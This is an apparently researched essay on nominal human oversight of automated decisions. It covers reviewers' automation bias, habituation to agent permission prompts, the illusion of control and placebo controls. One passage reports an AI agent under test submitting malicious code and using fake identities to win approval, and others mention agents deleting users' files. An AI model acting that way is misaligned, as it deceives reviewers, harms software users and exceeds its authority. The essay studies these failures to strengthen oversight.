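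Five answers are only anecdotal evidence, as Douer and colleagues acknowledge. The critics had a point, because the supervisor had filled the ruined tank half an hour earlier and a quick call to him would have shown that the alert was false. The calculation didn't include that option. But the factory's tanks produce more than 140 alerts a day, and the operator had no particular reason to call about this one.

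An average over thousands of alerts can't settle who is to blame for a single event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes separate measures for single events. One estimates how much the operator's understanding of the situation came from her own observations rather than the machine's. The other rates how reasonable her action was given what she knew at the time, with the best available action scoring 1 and worse ones scoring closer to 0. An operator could therefore act reasonably and still cause a bad outcome.

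People can judge their own influence fairly well under good conditions. In the 2019 rectangle experiments, Douer and Meyer found a correlation of 0.94 between the students' average ratings of their own contribution and the average measured scores across six experimental conditions. The students learned after every answer whether they had been right, which few real reviewers do. Even so, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on their actual contribution.

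In the 2022 experiment, a second student sat behind each inspector and watched. The quality of the aid affected the observers' ratings of the inspector's contribution less than it affected the inspectors' own ratings. On a seven-point scale, inspectors rated their contribution at 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the good one, while observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. Douer and Meyer suggest that a manager who sees less of the work might misjudge a worker's contribution more, but they did not test managers.

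Other studies also found that people blame the human supervisor. PAVE's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed the driver for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That is reasonable if the supervision is real, but if it is nominal, the company has given the supervisor more of the blame without more control.

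Supervisors may also blame themselves for outcomes they could not change. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, depending on their group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose. People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. However, some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have avoided.

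Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by adding a pseudo-choice, an extra option that makes no useful difference. Like Sterz and colleagues, they hold that moral responsibility requires both influence and understanding, so a supervisor is not morally responsible just because she has the title or feels responsible.

After an incident, an investigator can partly test whether a different reviewer would have changed the outcome by giving other qualified reviewers a disguised copy of the case, with the same screen, information and time limit. If nearly all of them approve it too, disciplining the reviewer who signed off is unlikely to prevent the next failure.

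## Why reviewers approve without checking

Reviewers who miss most of the planted errors in a test may be bored, rushed, too trusting of the machine or afraid to object, and some errors can't be detected from the information reviewers have. Each problem needs a different fix, and the pattern of missed errors is the auditor's best first clue to the cause.

### Reading the pattern of misses

| Result of the test | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
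|---|---|---|
| The catch rate falls through the session | Habituation or tiredness | Give some reviewers a break halfway through, and others a different kind of request |
| The catch rate is low from the start | Automation bias | Hide the machine's recommendation on a random half of the files |
| The catch rate is low from the start | Too little time | Give a random half of the reviewers twice as long |
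| The catch rate is low from the start | Missing or lost skill | Remove both the recommendation and the time limit |
| The reviewer noticed the error but approved it | Disagreeing costs her something, or her job rewards something else | Ask for a second verdict that her managers will never see |
| Nobody could have seen the error | The request leaves out what matters | Show an expert the same screen with no time limit, then add the missing information |

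The auditor should start with the last row, because an error that reviewers can't see on their screen lowers the catch rate at any hour and for any reviewer. If a colleague found every planted error beforehand using only that screen, the auditor can rule out this cause for the test, but not for the real errors that get through.

The other checks change one thing at a time. Suppose the reviewers in the invented benefits office catch 20% of planted errors. If they catch 50% of similar errors when the screen hides the machine's recommendation, the recommendation was causing them to miss errors. If they still catch 20%, the auditor can try doubling their time. Reviewers who miss the errors with no recommendation and no deadline probably don't know what to look for.

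Tiredness and habituation are harder to tell apart because a break helps with both. Switching to a different kind of request is a better test, since it should restore attention more in a habituated reviewer than in a tired one.

Several causes can also act together. A reviewer with ten seconds per file has little choice but to trust the machine. Her approvals will look like automation bias until she has more time.

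### Habituation to repeated prompts

People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Psychologists call this *habituation*, and it could explain why Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

Something similar may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed for public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%, and their comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone.

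Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise in approvals, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has fewer comments to write. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Planting equally difficult errors early and late in the study would distinguish between the two explanations.

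Habituation does more damage when software treats repeated approvals as a preference. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they answer agents' permission requests. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. If a tool offers to stop asking after 40 approvals, a tired user can grant it standing permission with one more click.

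*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. It proposes, as a hypothesis for future studies, that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session, but the survey did not test this.

But habituation can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a 2026 experiment with far fewer requests. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and planning a trip. Salerno and colleagues report that people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Eighteen requests are hardly enough to cause habituation, though participants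 may have cared less about a simulated inbox than about their own.

### Automation bias

Wrong advice can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

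| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop in accuracy overstates how much the wrong suggestions misled the radiologists, because the correct suggestions presumably helped them. To isolate the harm, an auditor would compare the ratings made after wrong suggestions with ratings of the same images by people who saw no suggestion. Still, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right.

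*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested what happens when an aid deteriorates while people are using it. According to Neely's summary in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), the researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Just six physicians (12.5%) mentioned the decline without being prompted, and when the researchers asked about it directly, 37.5% reported noticing one.

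The 58% accuracy is weaker evidence of deference than it may seem. If the aid was wrong every time, physicians had to reject its advice to answer correctly, and they did so more often than not. Most of them still didn't report that the aid had got worse. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard with what they saw, so some wrong answers may reflect confusing evidence rather than deference to the aid.

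One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called *cognitive forcing*, but this did not improve performance. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

That is surprising, because seeing a machine's answer first can make people more deferential. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research that found this effect in physicians as well as laypeople. Both results can be right, because judging first protects a reviewer only if her first judgment is good, and the mismatched cues may have made the physicians' first judgments worse. With only 48 participants, the 13-point gap may also be partly chance. The trial therefore does not support judging first as a remedy, but it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

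The study also tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. The aid failed more abruptly than most systems do. A gradual decline might be harder to notice, but people would have more time to do so.

### Too little time

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-generated code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

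Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle were somewhat more likely to say this (a correlation of 0.22). Wu and colleagues hypothesize that demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't understand. The reverse is also possible, since supervising an agent is harder for someone who has lost track of its code.

Time pressure also changes what people choose to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as focusing on borderline grades. Some focused on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which makes the job more bearable but is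 a poor way to find errors.

None of this shows how many more errors the same people would catch with more time. An office can find out by giving a random half of its reviewers smaller caseloads and planting the same errors in both groups' cases. If the reviewers with smaller caseloads catch barely more of the errors, lack of time was not the main problem.

### Requests that show a command but not its effect

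A user can read every word of a request and still have no way of telling what approving it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. They include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm.

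User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent acted with automatic approval, usually because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not give the user enough information to decide. Six reports must belong to both groups, since the counts add up to 111.

In the 80 cases of automatic approval, the users had no requests to read, so these cases aren't unread confirmations. Zhong and colleagues explain that people accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. People also accept risk when a protection gets in the way of their work. One user turned off a safeguard against deletion so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

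The 31 uninformative requests have a different cause. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code that file contains. An expert who saw only that line would do no better, so training the user to read more carefully would not help.

These counts don't show how often approvals fail, because people seldom write public reports about agents that work properly. The classification also has no category for users who approved a clear request without reading it, which people may be reluctant to admit in public. User review was seldom the only problem. The AI model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software that runs its commands contributed to 218.

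Even a simple command can be impossible to judge without context. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of an online game in which people decided whether to approve agents' commands. One disputed command read a settings file in which some programmers store secret keys. The command is dangerous if the file contains keys and much less so if it doesn't, and players weren't told which was the case. A blog post about a game is weak evidence of how people behave at work, but the command would be just as ambiguous there.

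Wu and colleagues found a hint that showing an action's effects might help. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, less often approved four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. This may be because diffs give people something concrete to check, or because careful people are more likely to inspect them. Another of the survey's hypotheses is that previews of an action's effects would lead to closer review and better decisions.

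### Noticing an error and approving it anyway

A reviewer may see a problem and decide that objecting isn't worth it. At Poland's job centres, counsellors who feared repercussions from supervisors had a reason not to change the computer's answer. Even without a threat of punishment, a reviewer may let a known fault through if her job rewards something other than correcting it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in 2023 with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). For each of 12 pairs of applicants, the professionals chose whom to hire or lend to. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to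 a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the third group that its AI took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, they were as likely to follow this generic AI as the second group was to follow the fair one. Without an AI, the professionals had favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

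Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, these participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not approving everything. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. When participants departed from the AI's advice, they were partly following their own preferences, and their choices did not cancel out the AI's discrimination.

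The payments may have contributed. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well or repaid more money, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The payments did not reward fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

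The experiment did not punish anyone for disagreeing, so it can't show how much penalties matter. An auditor who suspects that penalties deter reviewers can ask them to decide the same cases twice, once for the official record and once in confidence. If reviewers reject many more planted errors in confidence, they can see the errors, and the auditor should find out what stops them from rejecting those errors on the record.

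### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to check its work. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies at four medical centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of procedures done without AI.

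Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before doctors started using the AI. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. These explanations are hard to distinguish in a study that compares two periods.

An ordinary office could easily miss a loss of skill. While the machine is right, a reviewer who approves its recommendations is right too, so nobody sees how well she would decide alone. To check, the office could give each reviewer a few cases without the machine's recommendation before it introduces the system, and comparable cases every few months afterwards. New staff need the same test, because someone who learned the job with the machine may never have had the skill.

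### The people or the task

Reviewers differ in how readily they approve. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In Yu and colleagues' study, 52% of reviewers became more approving over time, but 28% became less so.

People who review some of their work carefully often approve other parts without looking closely. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

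Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps experienced developers rely on watching the agent work and interrupting it. Wu and colleagues also hypothesize that people who do this look less closely at approval requests. These figures are all self-reported, and quickly approving a familiar, low-risk action may be sensible.

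People can review well, even under pressure. In July 2026, an AI agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the maintainer refused, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). A student had helped by warning that the code contained malware, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports. The institute says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) similarly consider vigilance an unreliable safeguard in medicine.

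The task seems to explain more of the missed errors than the reviewers do. Even very experienced radiologists did badly when the advice was wrong, and diligence would not reveal information missing from a request. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is a partial exception, because its participants had a warning and were free to disagree, yet their own preferences still shaped their choices. But the task mattered there too, since the payments gave participants a reason to overlook the discrimination.

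An office can test whether the queue or the reviewer is responsible for missed errors by moving its weakest reviewer to a shorter queue with clearer files and giving the old queue to its best reviewer. If their catch rates swap, over enough planted errors to rule out luck, the managers should fix the queue before they blame the reviewer.

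## Whether a control that does nothing makes people feel in control

People who install dummy thermostats often say the devices keep everyone happy, usually because the complaints stopped. But the shop employee with the fake dial may have stopped complaining because she felt in charge, because somebody had finally taken her seriously, or because she had given up. Experiments can separate the feeling of being in charge from these other explanations, and the largest ones suggest that a control that does nothing adds little to that feeling.

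### Langer's lottery tickets

Much of the claim's credibility comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), in which she argued that people become too confident of winning a game of chance if it has features of a game of skill. The features she tested were choice, competition, familiarity and involvement.

In Langer's best-known study, 53 office workers each bought a $1 ticket in a lottery with a $53 prize. About half chose their own ticket, and the others took the one they were handed. Shortly before the draw, Langer asked what they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) also describes a study of involvement, in which some people learned their ticket's three numbers over several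 days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap the tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

But a high asking price doesn't show that the owner thinks her ticket is more likely to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1996), in *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?*, gave 61 students tickets and offered each an expensive chocolate truffle for swapping tickets with a classmate. Of the 36 who refused, only five thought their own ticket had the better chance, and four thought it had a worse one. When the researchers made a similar offer with pens instead of tickets, more than 90% of students agreed to swap.

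Bar-Hillel and Neter think the students feared regretting the swap. That could also explain the prices in Langer's study, since people may expect to feel worse about giving up a winning ticket if they picked it themselves. But the students were not consistently more willing to swap when they knew they would never find out whether their old ticket had won.

### Seventeen experiments on choice

Other researchers struggled to reproduce the lottery result. Gelman's *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) recounts four failed attempts by Kühberger and colleagues in 1995. In the most thorough attempt, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. They had expected the effect to be robust.

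In one experiment, people either chose a number from one to six or received one at random. They then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. Across the first nine experiments, which used lotteries and identical-looking chocolates, people who had a choice were no more confident of a good result than people who had no choice.

The measures could detect real control. When all the numbers had the same chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When some numbers had better odds and people could see which, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

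Choosers did seem more confident in a few later experiments, which asked people to estimate the chance that a box contained a prize. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6% chance on average, and people with an assigned box gave theirs 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that some of the choosers had believed from the start that one box was better and had picked that one.

People who choose a box can look more confident than people who are assigned one, even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 people in 100 think that one of the three boxes has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while the remaining 70 think all three are equal. If everyone chooses, those 30 take their favourite, and the average estimate for a person's own box is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 33.3%, or about 38%. If the boxes are assigned at random, the average is 33.3%.

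To test this explanation, the researchers asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. Although everyone had been told that the chances were equal, 33% of these people in one experiment and 26% in another gave unequal estimates. Choosing did not strengthen such beliefs. In the first of these experiments, people gave their favourite box a 39.9% chance on average before choosing and 38.4% afterwards.

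In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, a separate team (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) got the same result with 3,064 people. Unequal estimates came from 22.0% of people who had chosen a box, 22.2% of people who had been assigned one, and 20.7% of people who had not yet received one. Belief in things like fate and horoscopes predicted unequal estimates much better than having a choice did.

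Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little, but they suspect that Klusowski and colleagues refuted a simplified version of Langer's idea. People who play real lotteries often pick birthdays because those numbers already seem special to them. Langer also named three features besides choice, and the 17 experiments did not test them.

### Where the illusion does appear

Early success can make people overrate their control. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated a 1975 experiment by Langer and Roth in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022). In the new study, 289 people guessed the results of 30 coin tosses, which a computer had fixed so that everyone guessed right exactly 15 times. Afterwards, people whose correct guesses came mostly at the start remembered about 1.5 more of them than people whose correct guesses came mostly at the end. They also expected to get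 about six more right in the next 100 tosses, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. The effects were smaller than in the 1975 experiment.

Similarly, if a reviewer's first few objections happen to be followed by the changes she wanted, she may believe in a nonfunctional control for longer than the later evidence justifies.

An inert control has also calmed people in distress. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some had a dial they believed could lower the carbon dioxide level. The dial did nothing, but these patients had fewer panic symptoms and felt less anxious than the others.

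This is consistent with the lottery results. The experimenters told the patients that the dial worked, whereas Klusowski and colleagues gave people no reason to think that choosing would help. The panic experiment also measured fear rather than estimates of the odds. Someone who badly wants a way out may take comfort from a control she has been told works, even if picking a lottery number would make no difference to how she feels.

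### Placebo sliders on social media

Feed settings are closer to the controls that people use on automated systems. In another paper called *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in their feed were. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, even if it only shuffled the posts. The shuffling slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, according to a figure Vaccaro later gave researchers who repeated the experiment. People often held themselves responsible when the results weren't what they expected, whether or not the slider worked.

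Vaccaro and two of her co-authors were among those researchers. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working popularity slider, some had a slider that only shuffled the posts, and some had none. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between the working slider and a shuffled feed without a slider. The estimated effect of the placebo slider was therefore no larger than that.

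The experiment also tested four possible reasons why a placebo slider might please people.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What the main experiment found |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed, so they feel that it has | People who use the slider feel more in control, and therefore more satisfied | Small increases in both |
| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | Even a trivial button makes people who click it more satisfied | No clear increase from a button that swapped the first two threads |
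| Sovereignty: people value being able to take control | People with a slider are more satisfied even if they never touch it | No increase |
| Randomness: shuffling brings up fresher or more surprising posts | A shuffled feed is more satisfying even without a slider | No increase |

Only the first prediction came true, and the effect was small. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Only 28% of the people who were offered the slider used it, so the average increase across everyone offered it was about one percentage point.

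Even the increase from 8% to 12% may not be entirely due to the slider. Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned who got a slider, but people chose whether to use it, and those who did might have felt more in control anyway. The researchers adjusted for how much control people generally believe they have over their lives, but no adjustment can rule out every such difference.

Hsu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments that were closer to the 2018 original, with regular Twitter users who saw their own feeds, but the effect was still small across the 123 people they analysed. One remaining explanation for the much larger effect in 2018 is that the feed then showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, which was useful even if the slider ignored popularity. In 2025, people could get more posts by scrolling. If this explanation is right, the 2018 slider let people see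 more posts even though it didn't let them choose popular ones, and some of the extra satisfaction was not a placebo effect.

### Asking reviewers how much control they have

Auditors can ask reviewers how much authority they feel they have, but the wording of the question matters. Hsu and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with "I felt in control" and with "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control". The answers were only loosely related (a correlation of 0.36 after the second scale was reversed), though they should have been near opposites. In the follow-up experiments, people who had a slider and ignored it also seemed to feel more in control, but they were no more satisfied. The researchers suspect these people meant they could have changed the feed, while people who used the slider meant they had changed it.

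Reviewers need separate questions about their power over an outcome and their actual influence on it, such as "Could you have stopped this payment?" and "Did your answer change what happened to it?" A programmer who approves every command unread can truthfully say that they could have stopped a command and that their answer did not change what happened to it.

Questions about responsibility measure something else. In their experiments, Douer and Meyer asked students acting as quality inspectors how much they agreed with statements such as "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process". A reviewer could agree strongly because her contract makes her responsible, even if she thinks the machine decides everything. Their other statements, such as one that the student could have done about as well without the system, are closer to questions about influence.

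Answers may also reflect what people have been told about a system. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adapting the difficulty to help them, though no AI was involved. These people expected to do better, and in one of the two experiments they rated their own performance higher afterwards, but the supposed help had no significant effect on their error rate. If a company has just told its reviewers that they have the final say, many may simply repeat that when asked.

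### Predictions and bets

Reviewers find it harder to repeat a slogan when they are asked for a number. The auditor can show a reviewer a payment and ask, "If you refused this, what is the chance that it would go out anyway?" She can ask the same about correcting the payment or leaving the request unanswered. Each prediction can turn out to be wrong, unlike a statement such as "I feel in control."

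She should ask everyone in the same format. When Klusowski and colleagues asked choosers to enter a percentage for each box, 16.7% gave their own box a better than equal chance, but only 5.1% picked "more likely" when the options were "more likely", "equally likely" and "less likely". A change of format between two surveys could look like a change in how much authority people feel they have.

The auditor could also borrow the betting experiment. She gives each reviewer a small sum and lets them bet as much of it as they like that a test payment they refuse will be stopped. A reviewer who says her refusals always work but bets nothing probably has doubts she didn't want to report in a survey. Some people dislike gambling, though, so the auditor should also have each person bet on something with known odds and compare the two bets.

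Hsu and colleagues did not ask people what they expected of the slider, because earlier marketing research had found that such questions strengthen the effect of expectations. An auditor can test whether asking early makes a difference by putting the questions to a random half of the reviewers before a test and to the other half only afterwards.

### Intentional binding

Psychologists also have a measure that doesn't require people to judge their own control. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and uses a fast-moving clock hand to report when each event happened. People who press the key deliberately tend to report the two events as closer together than they were. Patrick Haggard and colleagues described this effect, called *intentional binding*, in 2002. They also found that when magnetic stimulation of the brain made the person's finger move, people reported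 the events as farther apart than they were. Many researchers have since used the shortened interval as a sign of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something by one's own action.

Others doubt that the effect has much to do with agency. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that the interval also seems shorter when a machine presses the key, so people may be responding to any cause and effect, not only to their own actions. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw and heard with and without an intentional action, and found equally large shifts in both cases.

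The measure would not suit most reviewers even if these disputes were settled. It works over fractions of a second, while the effect of refusing a payment may not be apparent for a day. After clicking, the reviewer immediately sees a message such as "request refused", which a disconnected button can produce as well as a working one. A strong binding effect might therefore show only that the screen responds quickly.

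### Comparing felt authority with causal influence

How much authority people feel they have is most informative when compared with a measurement of how much they actually have. The auditor can match each question about felt authority to one of the tests she has already run.

| Question for the reviewer | Measurement to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Of 100 payments you refused, how many would be stopped? | The share of refused test payments that the system stopped |
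| Of 100 wrong recommendations, how many would you catch? | The catch rate on planted errors |
| Of 1,000 decisions, how many would have been different without you? | The difference between reviewed cases and similar cases that skipped review |

Suppose the reviewers in the invented benefits office predict on average that the system would stop 95 of 100 refused payments, but in a test it stops only 30 of 50. The true rate is probably between about 46% and 74%, so the reviewers are overrating the control, and its connection needs fixing. Suppose instead that the system stops all 50, but the reviewers expect to catch 80 of 100 errors and catch only 20. In that case the control works, and the reviewers are overestimating how well they check. A single question about feeling in control would not have distinguished these two cases.

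The auditor should compare reviewers' estimates with their actual catch rates rather than rely on a correlation between the two. The near-perfect correlation that Douer and Meyer found shows that their students knew when they were contributing more or less, but not that they knew how much, because a 5 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular share of the outcome. Every reviewer in an office could overestimate her catch rate by 40 percentage points and the correlation could still be perfect.

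The office could test whether merely having a button makes reviewers feel in control by running a training session with invented cases. It would randomly assign reviewers to three equal groups. One would have a working refuse button, another would have a button that only displayed a message, and the third would have no button. If the first two groups felt equally in control, and more so than the third, the feeling would depend on having a button rather than on what it does. The slider experiment gives some reason to expect this, because using the placebo slider raised feelings of control at least as much as using the working one. The office should tell reviewers about the deception as soon as the session ends.

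### From lotteries and feeds to professional reviewers

None of the lottery or feed experiments tested people whose job is to approve decisions, so they don't show how many reviewers feel in charge of a process they don't influence. The lottery players made a single choice for a small prize, and the Twitter users browsed for a minute with nothing at stake, whereas a benefits reviewer handles thousands of cases and may lose her job over one of them.

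The effect could be stronger in reviewers. Like the panic patients, they have heard from someone in authority that the control works. Their work also encourages false beliefs about cause and effect. Clark and Wohl note that people tend to connect their actions with good outcomes when they act often and good outcomes are common. A reviewer who approves 1,000 recommendations, 950 of them correct, sees 950 good results follow her clicks, though nearly all of them would have happened without her.

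The effect could also be weaker, because reviewers have months to notice that their refusals achieve nothing. But they will notice only if they sometimes refuse and then find out what happened next.

The lottery and slider experiments also tested only placebo controls, not nominal sign-offs. They did not measure whether people overestimate how carefully they check what they approve, as a programmer who clicks through permission prompts may do.

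The experiments weaken one argument for keeping a placebo control, that people will be satisfied as long as they have something to press. About seven in ten people who were offered the placebo slider never touched it. When Klusowski and colleagues let 152 people either choose a chocolate or have one picked at random, 69% chose the random pick. A manager who keeps an approval step that has no effect, on the grounds that staff like having a say, should check whether staff actually want one.

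## What nominal oversight does to trust

A human signature can reassure people who never meet the reviewer, which gives an office another reason to keep a nominal sign-off. Whether this reassurance helps them depends on how reliable the decisions are. Suppose claimants believe that a benefits office gets 95 of every 100 decisions right. They trust the office too much if it gets only 80 right, and too little if it gets 99 right. An auditor can measure their trust with a survey, but to judge whether that trust is appropriate, she also has to measure how often the decisions are right.

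Different groups also trust different things, and see different evidence.

| Who trusts | What they rely on | What they usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | The machine's recommendations | The recommendation and the file, but seldom how the case turned out |
| People subject to the decisions | The decision they receive | One letter with a signature |
| Managers, regulators and the public | The whole arrangement | A policy that requires a human check, and perhaps an override rate |

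Too much trust makes reviewers check less, claimants appeal less and managers order fewer tests. The groups may also rely on each other. A reviewer may approve a doubtful file because the claimant can appeal, while the claimant may not appeal because a person signed the letter.

### A fall in reliability that nobody sees

Suppose the invented benefits office sends 1,000 decisions a week, and its program is right 95% of the time. Then the benefit rules change, nobody updates the program, and its accuracy falls to 80%. The letters look the same and the same person signs them. The table compares a reviewer who signs everything with one who corrects 90% of the errors and leaves the correct recommendations alone.

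| Each week | Program right 95% of the time | Program right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters, if the reviewer signs everything | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong letters, if she corrects 90% of errors | 5 | 20 |
| Refusals in the log, if she signs everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals in the log, if she corrects 90% of errors | 45 | 180 |

The careful reviewer keeps at least 98% of the letters correct, and her refusals quadruple, so her manager can see that something has gone wrong with the program. With the nominal sign-off, the share of correct letters falls from 95% to 80%, but neither the signature nor the override rate changes. Claimants who believed that 95% of decisions were correct now overestimate the office's accuracy by 15 points. A sceptic who always believed 80% is now correct only by luck, because her trust didn't respond to the change either.

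Appeals would eventually rise, though they may take months to arrive. If one in 20 people with a wrong decision appealed, the office would receive ten such appeals a week instead of two or three. This increase is much harder to notice than 135 extra refusals.

### Letting people adjust an algorithm slightly

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its answers, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, and could use either their own or a statistical model's. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

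In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model if they had to accept its predictions unchanged, and 76% chose it if they could adjust each one by up to 10 points. The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much people could adjust the predictions.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
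| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
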